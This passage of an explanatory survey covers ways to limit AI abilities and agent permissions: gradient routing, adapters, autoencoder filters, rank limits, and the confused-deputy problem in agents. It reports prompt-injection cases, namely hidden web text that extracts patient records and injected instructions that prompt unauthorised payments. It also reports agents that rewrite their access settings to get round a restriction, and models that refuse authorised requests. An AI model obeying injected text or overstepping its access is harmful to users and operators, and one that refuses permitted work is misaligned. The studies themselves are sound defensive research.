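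During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model learn from it. For a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module make predictions together. The virology module always learns from the batch, while the shared weights, including the core, learn from it with a probability the developer chooses. For a batch of general text, the core always learns. A randomly chosen module is occasionally switched on as well, so that the core works well with or without one. Anthropic's summary describes the simplest setting, in which the shared weights never learn from sensitive text. In the main experiment, they learned from half of the sensitive batches.

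Roland and colleagues measure the results with a *compute ratio*. They first record how the loss of an ordinary model, trained on all the data, falls during training. For any other model M and any subject D, the ratio is then

CR(M, D) = *s*(loss of M on D) / *s*(final loss of the ordinary model on D)

where *s* converts a loss into the number of training steps at which the ordinary model reached it. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The ideal is 1 or more for subjects the model should keep and 0 for those it should lose. In practice even a perfectly filtered model stays well above 0, because a model that knows English and general science can already predict a lot of a virology paper. The useful comparison is therefore between GRAM and filtering, not between GRAM and 0.

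The ratio helps explain why the core should sometimes learn from sensitive text. In tests on children's stories sorted by topic, the ratio was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on retained ones when the core never learned from sensitive text, and 0.89 and 1.04 when it always did. Keeping sensitive text from the core therefore improved removal but weakened the model when the module was on, the same trade-off that Shilov and colleagues found.

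### The test on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general papers were a control, because without them a virology module might have seemed useful only because it had learned what a scientific paper looks like.

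They compared GRAM with five separately filtered models, one trained without any of the four subjects and four trained with one subject each. On average, GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on general text, on the subject left on and on the subjects removed. Virology reached a ratio of about 0.98 with its module on, so this design largely fixes the problem that made selective gradient masking a poor switch.

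The group then tried to restore each removed subject by fine-tuning on 512 passages, going over them up to 200 times. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering. An unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text, lost most of its effect. In the same test on the children's stories, with a smaller sample, fine-tuning raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering, but from 0.84 to 0.98 for MaxEnt.

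This is good evidence that GRAM can resist a casual attacker but weak evidence that it can resist a determined one, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with about 600 times as much text. A test of that size is more important for GRAM than for filtering, because GRAM's core learned from half of the virology batches and might hold traces of virology knowledge that a small sample cannot bring out.

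They also measured only loss. Loss usually predicts how well a model does on practical tasks, but an average over every word in a virology paper doesn't show whether the model could help someone troubleshoot a dangerous experiment.

### Cost and scale

GRAM produced all five profiles in one run, using the same computation as one ordinary model, while filtering needed five runs. Filtering needs one run per profile, so the saving would grow with more profiles, and switching on several modules at once would allow all 16 possible profiles. The extra storage is modest, since each module is a tenth as wide as the core block and four add 40% to that part of the model. Only the modules in use have to run. On the children's stories, the group raised the number of switchable topics from 4 to 20. Retained topics stayed near 0.9 and removed ones between 0.65 and 0.74, though removal became slightly weaker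 as topics were added.

The scaling experiment covered seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The training data grew in proportion, and the four subjects always amounted to 1% of the general text. GRAM stayed close to a filtered model at every size, and the ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, which helps with any subject, while larger ones also learn specialised material that they cannot pick up elsewhere.

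The trend is encouraging, but the group trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters. GRAM's score on retained virology at 5 billion is also an outlier, probably because the researchers changed how they combined gradients and did not readjust another setting to match. More importantly, the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, while absolute ability matters more for judging danger. Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

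The removal also seemed to resist fine-tuning better in larger models, and Anthropic describes bypassing it as relatively harder and more expensive in them. Some of this trend probably comes from the test's design, because the researchers used the same 512 passages at every size. Those passages amounted to about a fifth of a subject's training text for the smallest model and about one five-hundredth for the largest, and the researchers expected this shrinking share to produce such a trend. Nobody has tried GRAM on a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones.

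### When half the labels are missing

All of these results assumed that every text had a correct label. In a separate experiment with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. A filter has to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the filtered model still trained on half of the sensitive material. GRAM trained the core and all four modules together on the unlabelled text.

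With the modules then switched off, GRAM's ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). Its ratio on general text was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Absorption probably explains the lower ratio on the four subjects. Once the virology module has specialised on labelled papers, most of what the model learns from unlabelled ones is also stored in that module, and is lost when the module is switched off.

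This may be GRAM's most useful property, since every real filter misses something. But the experiment had favourable conditions. Roland and colleagues had to shrink the core slightly and make the modules much smaller to get good performance. They also removed labels at random, so the labelled papers were representative of the unlabelled ones. A real classifier tends to miss documents that look unlike its usual targets, and a module might absorb those less well. Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors as an open question.

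### Low-rank adapters, a simpler rival

A developer can get switchable abilities without changing how pretraining works. They train one model on filtered data, freeze it, and then train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each sensitive subject. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a table of weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. In the 800-million-parameter test, *B* and *A* together held about a tenth as many numbers as *W*. Removing the adapter restores the filtered model exactly.

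With full labels, adapters did about as well as GRAM with the same amount of training, both in that test and across the scaling runs. GRAM's fivefold reduction in training is therefore relative to filtering, not adapters. The safety argument for adapters is also simpler, because the frozen model never trained on text labelled as sensitive. On the children's stories, adapters removed topics more thoroughly than GRAM (a ratio of 0.69 compared with 0.77) but had lower general performance (0.84 compared with 0.94).

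The researchers also trained adapters by GRAM's procedure and small blocks of neurons by the adapter procedure. The results depended on the procedure and hardly at all on whether it was used to train adapters or blocks of neurons. GRAM differs from the adapter procedure in that it separates subjects throughout pretraining, whereas the adapter procedure adds them afterwards.

That difference mattered when half the labels were missing. Adapters then scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, no better than filtering, because the frozen model had already learned from the unlabelled material. GRAM also did better with several subjects switched on together. Roland and colleagues caution that both results come from isolated experiments. However, their main test suited adapters, which may not have room for a subject with far more than 40 million tokens of text. Adapters are a sensible first choice for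 a developer with reliable labels and a few small subjects, while the case for GRAM is strongest when the labels are poor.

### Many sources, and models that already exist

One module per subject is practical for a handful of subjects but not for millions of separate sources. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, gave each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles its own switchable set of neurons. In each layer of a billion-parameter model, 500 neurons are always on, and each article's title determines which 100 of another 8,000 are on with them. The sets overlap, so the model doesn't grow with the number of articles. Switching off one article's set removed facts found only in that article but kept facts it shared with others. This suits a publisher who wants one article withdrawn, but it works less well for hazardous knowledge, because a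 technique described in several papers would remain in the always-on neurons unless the developer had grouped those papers as one source before training.

All of these methods have to begin before or during pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge within a model that was already pretrained. The model was a mixture of experts, in which only some of many sub-networks run for each token, and the method added new experts that the developer could later remove. With selective gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge after the removal, because masking keeps new knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't remove what they already hold. Adding two mechanisms that push out the old knowledge lowered the score to 64.3%, still far above chance, before a final cleanup.

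Developers train a model further after pretraining, to make it follow instructions and behave well. Nobody knows whether GRAM's separation survives this training, which could reinforce or erode it, according to Roland and colleagues. A developer would presumably have to route any virology in the new examples as carefully as in the original data. GRAM has not been applied to any Claude model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be".

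## Keeping only the abilities a task needs

Filtering, unlearning and GRAM all start from a list of subjects the developer considers dangerous, and the model keeps every ability that isn't on the list. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule starts from the task instead, so it requires denial by default, where the model gets only the abilities the task needs. A developer working from a list might remove virology from the laboratory agent but leave in its knowledge of how to forge a purchase authorisation, because nobody thought to list it.

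Applying least privilege to a model is not straightforward because, as *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) points out, someone first has to divide what the model learns into separate privileges and then define the smallest set the task requires.

### Refusing everything off the subject

The simplest approach is to train a model's behaviour. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) trained models to answer only questions that fit their purpose and refuse all others. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the researchers had varied examples of irrelevant questions, and circuit breaking did quite well when they didn't. Depending on examples is a weakness, because the model may answer an irrelevant question unlike any it was trained to refuse, whereas a file system that denies access by default needs no examples of what to deny.

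Delcourt, Baek and colleagues tried to restrict Meta's Llama 3.2 to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They tested it with a broad multiple-choice exam and counted refusals as wrong answers, so a well-restricted model should score near zero on other subjects. Telling the 3-billion-parameter version to refuse questions on those subjects lowered its humanities score only from 67% to 52%. Fine-tuning, which was meant to make one part of the network active only on permitted subjects, lowered it to 66%.

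A classifier that read the model's activations and blocked off-topic questions did far better, bringing the score on every other subject below 5%. It also blocked some permitted questions, lowering the score on science and mathematics from 51% to 44%, and from 38% to 20% in the 1-billion-parameter version. But the classifier only restricts access to an unchanged model, and the group trained it on questions from the subjects it was supposed to reject.

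### Passive scoping

In a thesis, Hernandez uses the term *passive scoping* for denial by default in AI. Hernandez argues that it would reduce concerns about jailbreaks and loss of control, and that researchers had done too little to achieve it by editing a finished model's weights or activations. Hernandez proposes doing this with filters made from sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations in a form that is easier to interpret. A single number in a layer's activations usually responds to many unrelated things. The autoencoder turns the activations *h* into a much longer list *z*, in which most entries are zero and each entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept. It then rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* of the original activations. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the usual form:

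*z* = *σ*(*W*(enc)*h* + *b*(enc)),  *ĥ* = *W*(dec)*z* + *b*(dec)

The *W*s and *b*s are learned numbers, and *σ* is a simple function applied to each entry. To make a filter, a developer can run text from the permitted task through the autoencoder, note which features activate, and set all the others to zero. This would block a feature for a hazardous technique even if nobody had thought of that technique, provided the permitted text never activated the feature.

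Hernandez found that the filters increased safety compared with LoRA fine-tuning and prompting, but that they "leave room for improvements". The result is plausible, since a prompt leaves every computation in the model available while a filter discards information. But the Llama results show that prompting is a weak baseline, and outperforming it doesn't establish that a filter would withstand a determined attacker.

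Such filters may be limited by how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) note that autoencoders trained on broad data often fail to reconstruct a significant part of them. Passing on only the reconstruction damages the permitted task, but adding the missing part back lets through material that no feature describes, which defeats denial by default. O'Neill and colleagues got better reconstruction by training on medical text alone. That should suit a filter for a single task. An autoencoder trained only on permitted text will also probably represent everything else badly, which is an advantage when the aim is to keep only the abilities the task needs.

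Farrell, Lau and Conmy got a more worrying result when they used features to remove biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. Setting the features to zero was ineffective, so they had to push them to negative values. Changing several features at once could remove several topics, but with side effects similar to or larger than those of RMU. They blocked only a few features, so a filter that blocks nearly all of them might do better. Still, a model can evidently keep an ability after losing the feature that seems to represent it. Researchers also disagree about how to test whether autoencoders capture everything a model represents. Sam Marks, for example, disputes that the usual experiments, which train simple classifiers on a few features, test this.

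A filter of this kind leaves the original weights in place, so anyone who can download the model can take it out.

### Least privilege as reachable computation

Rauba and colleagues, who presented their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, avoid having to identify concepts. They give the model a privilege setting *g* that limits how much of its internal computation can run on a given request. A *monitor* collects signals about the request, such as the prompt and perhaps the user's role. An *allocator* turns those signals into a value of *g*, and an *enforcer* applies that value inside the model. The allocator's goal is to

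minimise the average of *g*(*x*), subject to the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*₀

where *x* is a request, *y* is the model's answer, *r* scores the answer from 0 to 1, and *u*₀ is the performance the deployer requires.

The enforcer works on the tables of weights that transform one list of numbers into the next. It replaces a table *W* with a product *BA* of two other tables and uses only the first *g* columns of *B* and the first *g* rows of *A*:

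*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*(*g*)*a*(*g*)

Each term multiplies one column by one row and has a *rank* of one, where rank is the number of independent directions in which a table can produce output. A sum of *g* terms therefore has a rank of at most *g*. Rauba and colleagues call the result a *nested least-privilege network* because each setting contains all the terms of the settings below it.

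A table with two rows, (2, 1) and (1, 2), makes a small example. Writing a semicolon between rows, it splits into two terms:

[2, 1; 1, 2] = 1.5 × [1, 1; 1, 1] + 0.5 × [1, −1; −1, 1]

With both terms on, the input (3, 1) becomes (7, 5) and (1, 3) becomes (5, 7). At *g* = 1, only the first term runs. Its output depends only on the sum of the two numbers in the input, so both inputs become (6, 6), and no prompt can make this table give them different outputs. In a real language model, however, a layer's input is also added to its output, so later layers may still be able to use the difference.

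Cutting terms from a finished model ruins it, because ordinary training always uses all of them. Rauba and colleagues therefore train the model further, and at each step optimise it both at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank. After this extra training, performance declines gradually as *g* falls.

### What lowering the rank did

The main tests used three artificial tasks of adjustable difficulty: deciding whether brackets match, whether one string is longer than another, and whether a string contains a shorter one. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average rank used. Results are averaged over target accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95%. For "one fixed rank", the researchers picked the smallest rank that met the target on validation data. For "stepwise", the model started at the lowest rank and moved up whenever its answer was too uncertain.

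| Model and task | Full rank | Lowest rank | One fixed rank | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, brackets | 99% (2,048) | 87% (128) | 91% (469) | 90% (240) |
| Pythia-1B, length | 99% (2,048) | 96% (128) | 96% (128) | 96% (128) |
| Pythia-1B, substring | 100% (2,048) | 76% (128) | 92% (597) | 89% (291) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, brackets | 99% (896) | 92% (56) | 93% (75) | 94% (73) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, length | 99% (896) | 71% (56) | 92% (485) | 90% (223) |
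| Qwen2.5-0.5B, substring | 100% (896) | 78% (56) | 93% (299) | 90% (178) |

Stepwise allocation often used an average rank about half that of a fixed setting, with slightly lower accuracy, but it had to run the model several times on difficult questions. Low rank reduced accuracy most on hard problems, while easy ones remained solvable.

These tasks show that the control works smoothly, but abilities like bracket matching don't need to be restricted. For a more relevant test, Rauba and colleagues modified Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained it on about a billion tokens of general text, and lowered the rank of one block at a time. Most reductions barely affected performance on exam questions, while a few hurt particular subjects. The researchers then searched for combinations of up to nine reductions. They scored each combination by taking the average accuracy on subjects to keep and subtracting twice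 the average accuracy on subjects to suppress, with a heavy penalty if any kept subject lost more than one percentage point. They found settings that suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, with little harm to the other subjects tested.

This is the paper's best evidence that the method can control a recognisable ability, but the method doesn't deny abilities by default. The search needs a list of subjects to suppress, and abilities on neither that list nor the list of subjects to keep don't affect the score. A model tuned this way could lose chemistry but keep any other dangerous ability that the exam didn't cover.

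### Does a lower rank mean less privilege?

Rauba and colleagues say there is no reason to expect a given rank to match a given ability, and they call average rank a proxy. Their results show that it is a loose one. At its lowest setting, a third model, Llama-3.2-1B, had lost 94% of its privilege by the paper's measure but almost none of the ability tested, still scoring at least 96% on every task.

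The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that a higher *g* will do at least as well on every task. In the small example, the table can produce only pairs of equal numbers at *g* = 1 but any pair at *g* = 2, so the set of possible outputs grows with *g*. But the trained weights are fixed, and at *g* = 2 the input (3, 1) always gives (7, 5), never (6, 6). A higher setting therefore doesn't include the behaviour of a lower one. Rauba and colleagues say only that they generally expect performance to rise with *g*.

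A bigger problem for safety is that a request's difficulty doesn't indicate its danger. The plague instructions in the red-team study were simple, so if easy abilities survive at low rank, the ability to give them might too. The stepwise allocator also raises the rank when the model is uncertain, so someone asking for difficult help with a weapon would get more privilege. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that an agent should get wider access only with explicit authorisation. An allocator could check the user's role, as Rauba and colleagues suggest, but in their experiments it relied on the prompt alone. Minimising the average rank doesn't help either, since one dangerous request answered at full rank barely changes the average over a million harmless ones.

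Lowering the rank may still protect against repeated attempts in a way that refusal cannot. If a model has a probability *p* of giving a forbidden answer on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand, the chance over a thousand attempts is 63%. Rauba and colleagues argue that repeated attempts cannot recover an ability that the current setting puts out of reach. That would be true if the ability were entirely gone, but if any of it remains, the same formula applies.

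To test whether the ability was gone, Rauba and colleagues told Pythia-1B to ignore a bracket question and write a poem about the moon instead. At ranks of 512 and above, a probe could still read the correct answer from the model's activations. At ranks of 64 and below, it could not, and the model could no longer solve the problems when asked normally. This is some evidence that very low ranks remove the computation itself. But the lowest rank in Pythia's allocation tests was 128, where the model still answered 87% of the bracket questions correctly. Kaleem's experiments also showed that a probe can find nothing in a model that relearns the facts quickly. Rauba and colleagues concede that prompting or fine-tuning may recover suppressed abilities. Someone with the weights could also set *g* back to its maximum, since the method is designed to be reversible.

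### Building a narrow model

A more thorough form of denial by default is to use a model with only the abilities its task needs, either trained from scratch or extracted from a general model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reports obstacles to both approaches.

Michaud and colleagues first trained small networks to tell whether the number of ones among 16 particular bits in a longer string was odd or even. None of the 40 networks trained only on this task learned it within 2 billion examples. When the researchers added four easier tasks, each covering four of the 16 bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the original task, typically within 200 million examples. The networks apparently learned the small groups first and then combined them. Similarly, a model trained only on purchase orders might fail to become good at them because it never learned the simpler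 skills they depend on. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad body of text.

The alternative is to *prune* a general model, deleting the neurons that matter least to the chosen task and then retraining briefly to repair the damage. In the artificial networks, different skills often shared neurons, and pruning for one skill often left another partly recoverable. An extra round of training that penalised the use of many neurons prevented the unwanted skill from returning.

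Michaud and colleagues then pruned Llama-3.2-1B to predict Python code. For a given size and amount of training data, this worked much better than training a small model from scratch or distilling one from an 8-billion-parameter model. But deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model had no separate set of Python neurons to keep. Michaud and colleagues measured only how well the pruned models predicted Python, not what else they could still do, so the experiment doesn't show that pruning makes a model safer.

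They end by asking whether a general model's competence comes from many separate skills or from a single general algorithm, which matters for every method of this kind. If the skills are separate, it should be possible to extract the few that a task needs. If there is a single algorithm, it may be very hard to make a narrow model as strong as a general one.

### Can anyone specify what an agent needs?

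Denial by default requires a list of the abilities a task needs instead of a list of dangerous ones. For a program with one fixed job, the list of needs is usually easier to write. For a general agent it may not be, because the user can ask for something new at any time, and even a familiar job can have unexpected needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recognizes this problem and asks for a scope that is minimal for the current task and changes as the task does. Filtered and pruned models cannot change during a task. Models with switchable modules or adjustable ranks can, but somebody still has to decide what each new step requires.

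Dividing an agent into several can make the needs of each easier to state. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes creating separate agents for specific tasks and giving each only the data its task requires. The proposal concerns data, but a developer could also give each agent a model with only the abilities its task requires. In the laboratory, the agent that places orders has to match reagent names to catalogue numbers and fill in a form. A developer could write down these requirements and test whether a model meets them, and a small model might well be enough.

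The copy that reads papers, by contrast, has to understand whatever biologists publish next, so a list of the knowledge it needs would cover most of biology. Its developer could still deny it all unrelated knowledge by default, but within biology would have to list the dangerous parts instead, and that list would be incomplete.

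## Ambient authority, in agents and in weights

The agent that reads papers will keep many abilities that a particular request doesn't need, and it usually has permissions the request doesn't need either. Security researchers call the permissions problem ambient authority, and part of their analysis also applies to abilities.

Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world without keys, where each door opens by itself for the people it is set to admit. On Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file by supplying only its name, and the operating system checks whether the account the program is running under has permission. A system with ambient authority may check every request, but the program never indicates which of its rights a request relies on.

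### Hardy's compiler

The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its Fortran compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff also made the compiler record statistics on which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To permit this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

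The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the request because the compiler had the licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from both the user who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. It needed the licence to write statistics, but should have written the debugging output on the user's authority alone. The user presumably had no right to change BILL, so a request on the user's authority would have failed. But the compiler could send only a file name and could not indicate which authority applied.

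Hardy finds a problem with each of the obvious repairs. If the compiler rejected files in other directories, it would block users who had good reason to send output there. Rejecting everything in SYSX would block anyone with legitimate access to a file in it, and the directory didn't have that name when programmers wrote the debugging code. Rejecting BILL alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone might have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The debugging code had been correct until staff granted the licence for an unrelated purpose.

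Tymshare then added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. With this command, the request to overwrite BILL would have failed, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities did not involve files. Hardy preferred object capabilities, which combine the name of a resource with the right to use it.

### Why checking the program's identity doesn't help

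The operating system identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler did have the right to write to BILL. A stronger proof of identity would not have changed the outcome, because the system also needed to check on whose behalf the compiler was acting.

*ACLs Don't* (2009) makes the point about access control lists in general, which record who may use each resource. It argues that such lists cannot give correct decisions when more than two parties interact, because the system loses information it needs as messages pass between them. At Tymshare, the user chose the file name, but the operating system received it from the compiler with no record that it came from the user.

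Removing ambient authority lets a program avoid becoming a confused deputy, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Miller and colleagues note that someone who carries separate keys but tries all of them at every door can still use the wrong one. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved a related limit for a small formal programming language. Object capabilities prevented many attacks in which the attacker names the target explicitly, but not all those in which the attacker designates it implicitly. Stopping the rest without severely restricting programs required tracking where data had come from. This limit probably matters a lot for language models, because a sentence in a paper an agent reads can influence which of its tools the agent chooses without naming any of them.

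### An agent with a session's credentials

Suppose the laboratory agent starts each session with a library login, a database password and an account with the purchasing service, and then reads a paper from a stranger. If text in the paper leads the model to place an order, the purchasing service receives a request from an authorized account, just as Tymshare's operating system received one from an authorized compiler.

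*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's description to coding agents. One of the agent's two masters is the person who installed it, and the other is whatever outside document or tool description it last retrieved. The agent runs commands, uses inherited passwords and makes network connections under a single identity. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) adds that authority accumulates as users connect more tools. An agent connected to both an email account and a command line can receive an instruction by email and carry it out on the command line.

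A language model is also harder to correct than a compiler. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, so an attacker's text competes with the user's. The model's choices also vary, so a series of successful tests can put an upper bound on how often it fails but cannot show that it never will.

The security firm Quarkslab built a medical chatbot to demonstrate the problem. Its tool accepted a patient number from the model and returned that patient's records without checking who was logged in, so a user could ask for someone else's history. An instruction to discuss only the current patient stopped the direct request, but a hidden comment in a web page about diabetes still extracted the records. The firm fixed the tool by making it either check that the requested number matched the logged-in patient's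 or take the number from the session instead of from the model.

### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Many developers build agents with a framework, ready-made software that connects a model to its tools. Mellafe Zuvic's *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026) reported an audit of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. Mellafe Zuvic searched specific versions of their public code for a default check that compared the values in each tool call with a policy and blocked any call that failed.

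LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all limited which tools a model could use, but by default none checked whether a particular call should be allowed. LangChain and LangGraph found the requested tool by name, usually checked the format of the inputs, and ran it. LlamaIndex worked in much the same way. Stripe's toolkit let developers restrict the permitted actions and the access key, but within those limits it passed on whatever amount or customer the model supplied. Developers could add human approval to LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex.

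Exposing a refund tool allows the agent to issue refunds in general, but each call still needs authorisation, which means deciding whether the agent may issue this refund, for this amount, to this account. Checking the call's format is not enough, because an attacker's account number can be as well formed as the merchant's.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a simulated payment system. LangChain ran the call, and the account changed. A companion test on LlamaIndex showed the same gap. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the attacker's account was not on the operator's approved list. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, although an earlier version had accepted a payment amount that was "not a number".

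The prepared call stood in for a manipulated model, but real models produce such calls too. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models in which injected instructions presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of cases and the 15 flagship models in 19%. The test ran in a sandbox, and a single author wrote the scenarios.

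The audit provides good evidence about defaults but little about how many deployed agents are vulnerable. Mellafe Zuvic attacked no live service and did not examine Stripe's remote servers. The frameworks leave this check to the developers who use them, some of whom presumably add it.

### When a correct check still fails

A check on the values in a call protects only as well as its list of permitted values. Baig and colleagues studied services that hold data for many customers, where one account may have access to several of them. A tool typically takes a customer's identifier from the model and confirms that the account may read that customer's data. After a successful injection, the attacker can reach

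Reachable(*p*) = the union of Rows(*t*) over every *t* in *E*(*p*)

where *p* is the account, *E*(*p*) is the set of customers it may access, and Rows(*t*) is the data of customer *t*. The attacker can therefore reach the data of every customer on the account, even if the user was working on only one.

Their experiment covered eight model configurations and 373 trials. In 41 of these, the researchers gave the model a plausible pretext for reading data outside the current task, and the service validated the identifier correctly. The models tried to read the data in 26 trials, and the service supplied it every time. Quarkslab's fix worked because each patient was entitled to only one record.

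When Baig and colleagues removed the identifier from the tool, the model could no longer express the request. But in 12 of 56 trials, agents got around the tool by rewriting the setting that defined which data they could read.

These checks lack information about why the agent made the call. In their review of the field, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a decision should consider both who delegated the authority and where the content behind the request came from. Both matter when an agent reads an email inbox, because the agent needs permission to read it and the inbox contains text from strangers.

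*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten leading models could decide for themselves if a request was authorised, using 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contained the same request, but one detail, such as whether a verified colleague had written the document, made it authorised in only one of them. The paper also examined four systems related to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. None gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's permissions. OpenClaw's security policy assumes one trusted operator, but this doesn't help when the operator's documents come from other people.

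Without the distinguishing detail, models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs and handled both correctly in 5.8%. Labelling the source of each document and listing the session's permissions raised the share of pairs handled correctly to 49%. Models still carried out some unauthorised requests and failed to carry out 37% of authorised ones, often because the material seemed sensitive. An external check that blocked every unauthorised call would have raised the share only to 63%, since it cannot make a model act. Siu and colleagues conclude that authorisation belongs in the surrounding software. Their results support this, but also show that such software won't make an agent reliably useful.

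### Are a model's abilities ambient?

Rauba and colleagues observe that AI companies give every user the same underlying model, with the same weights, whatever the user's task requires. The researchers describe this as a failure of least privilege, but do not call it ambient authority. Doing so requires an argument that goes a step beyond theirs:

- Authority is ambient if a program can use it on any action without selecting a particular right.
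- Any request to an ordinary model can draw on any of the model's abilities without anyone selecting which ones it may use.
- A model's abilities are therefore ambient in a comparable sense.

The definition comes from Miller and colleagues, so the argument depends mostly on the claim about what a request can reach. A question about Spanish grammar makes little use of a model's knowledge of virology, but a differently worded request to the same model can reach it. Similarly, Tymshare's compiler had the authority to write to BILL on every run, though on most runs it didn't.

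A mixture-of-experts model still has ambient authority, even though only some of its sub-networks run for each token. A learned router chooses them from the text, so the person writing the prompt influences the choice. GRAM, which Roland and colleagues designed without such a router, is a partial exception.

Authority in a model's weights is still ambient when the model is trained to refuse some requests. Unix also refuses many requests, and its authority is ambient. A model trained to refuse judges the content and wording of a request, but doesn't require the requester to present a right to use a particular ability.

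An agent can also become something like a confused deputy. Suppose a developer enables a model's virology ability for a vaccine laboratory but withholds it from the public, and the laboratory connects its agent to a public inbox. A stranger emails a virology question and the agent answers it. The developer identified the laboratory correctly, yet the stranger has used an ability the developer meant to withhold. Switching abilities by deployment reduces the number available, but every request in that deployment can still use those left on.

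### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a permission, an ability isn't tied to a specific resource. Tymshare's staff could have listed the files that the compiler's licence covered, but there is no such list for a model's knowledge of virology. Hardy's solution, separate tokens for the statistics file and the user's output file, therefore has no exact equivalent for abilities in weights. A GRAM switch comes fairly close, but only testing can show what its module enables.

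Abilities also have no obvious grantor. The user and Tymshare each gave the compiler some authority and could have withheld it. A model learns virology from the work of many authors, none of whom granted it any authority, so it often makes no sense to ask on whose authority the model is using an ability. The question does have an answer in the vaccine example, because the developer decided who could use the virology module. But the developer granted access to a service, which is an ordinary permission.

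The most important difference for security is that people can rebuild an ability from public information, but can't gain a permission that way. Tymshare's user could never have gained the right to change BILL by reading more. Rauba and colleagues accept that the dangerous information in a model also exists elsewhere. They worry mainly that the model can explain it step by step to people without the usual training. Removing an ability from a model can make a harmful project harder, but it doesn't give the developer control over the knowledge.

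These objections show that abilities are not a kind of authority, and that developers cannot manage them simply by issuing tokens. But the analogy still holds in one respect. Neither an agent's ambient permissions nor an ordinary model's abilities are limited to what the task needs, so the possible damage depends on everything that is available. An attacker whose injection succeeds against the agent can try to use every permission in the session, just as a user who jailbreaks the model can try to use every ability in the weights.

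Reducing ambient authority means choosing what a request can reach before the model reads any untrusted text, and keeping that text from influencing the choice. A developer who sets a GRAM profile for a deployment does this, at least coarsely. The stepwise allocator that Rauba and colleagues tested does not, because it raises the model's privilege when the model is uncertain, and the wording of a prompt can affect the model's uncertainty.

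## Granting an agent narrow permissions from outside

The laboratory can decide what its agent may access before the agent reads any papers. The object-capability model, which Dennis and Van Horn proposed in 1966, enforces such limits by letting a program use only the resources it holds a reference to. According to Miller and Shapiro, a reference inseparably combines the resource's name, permission to use it and the means of using it.

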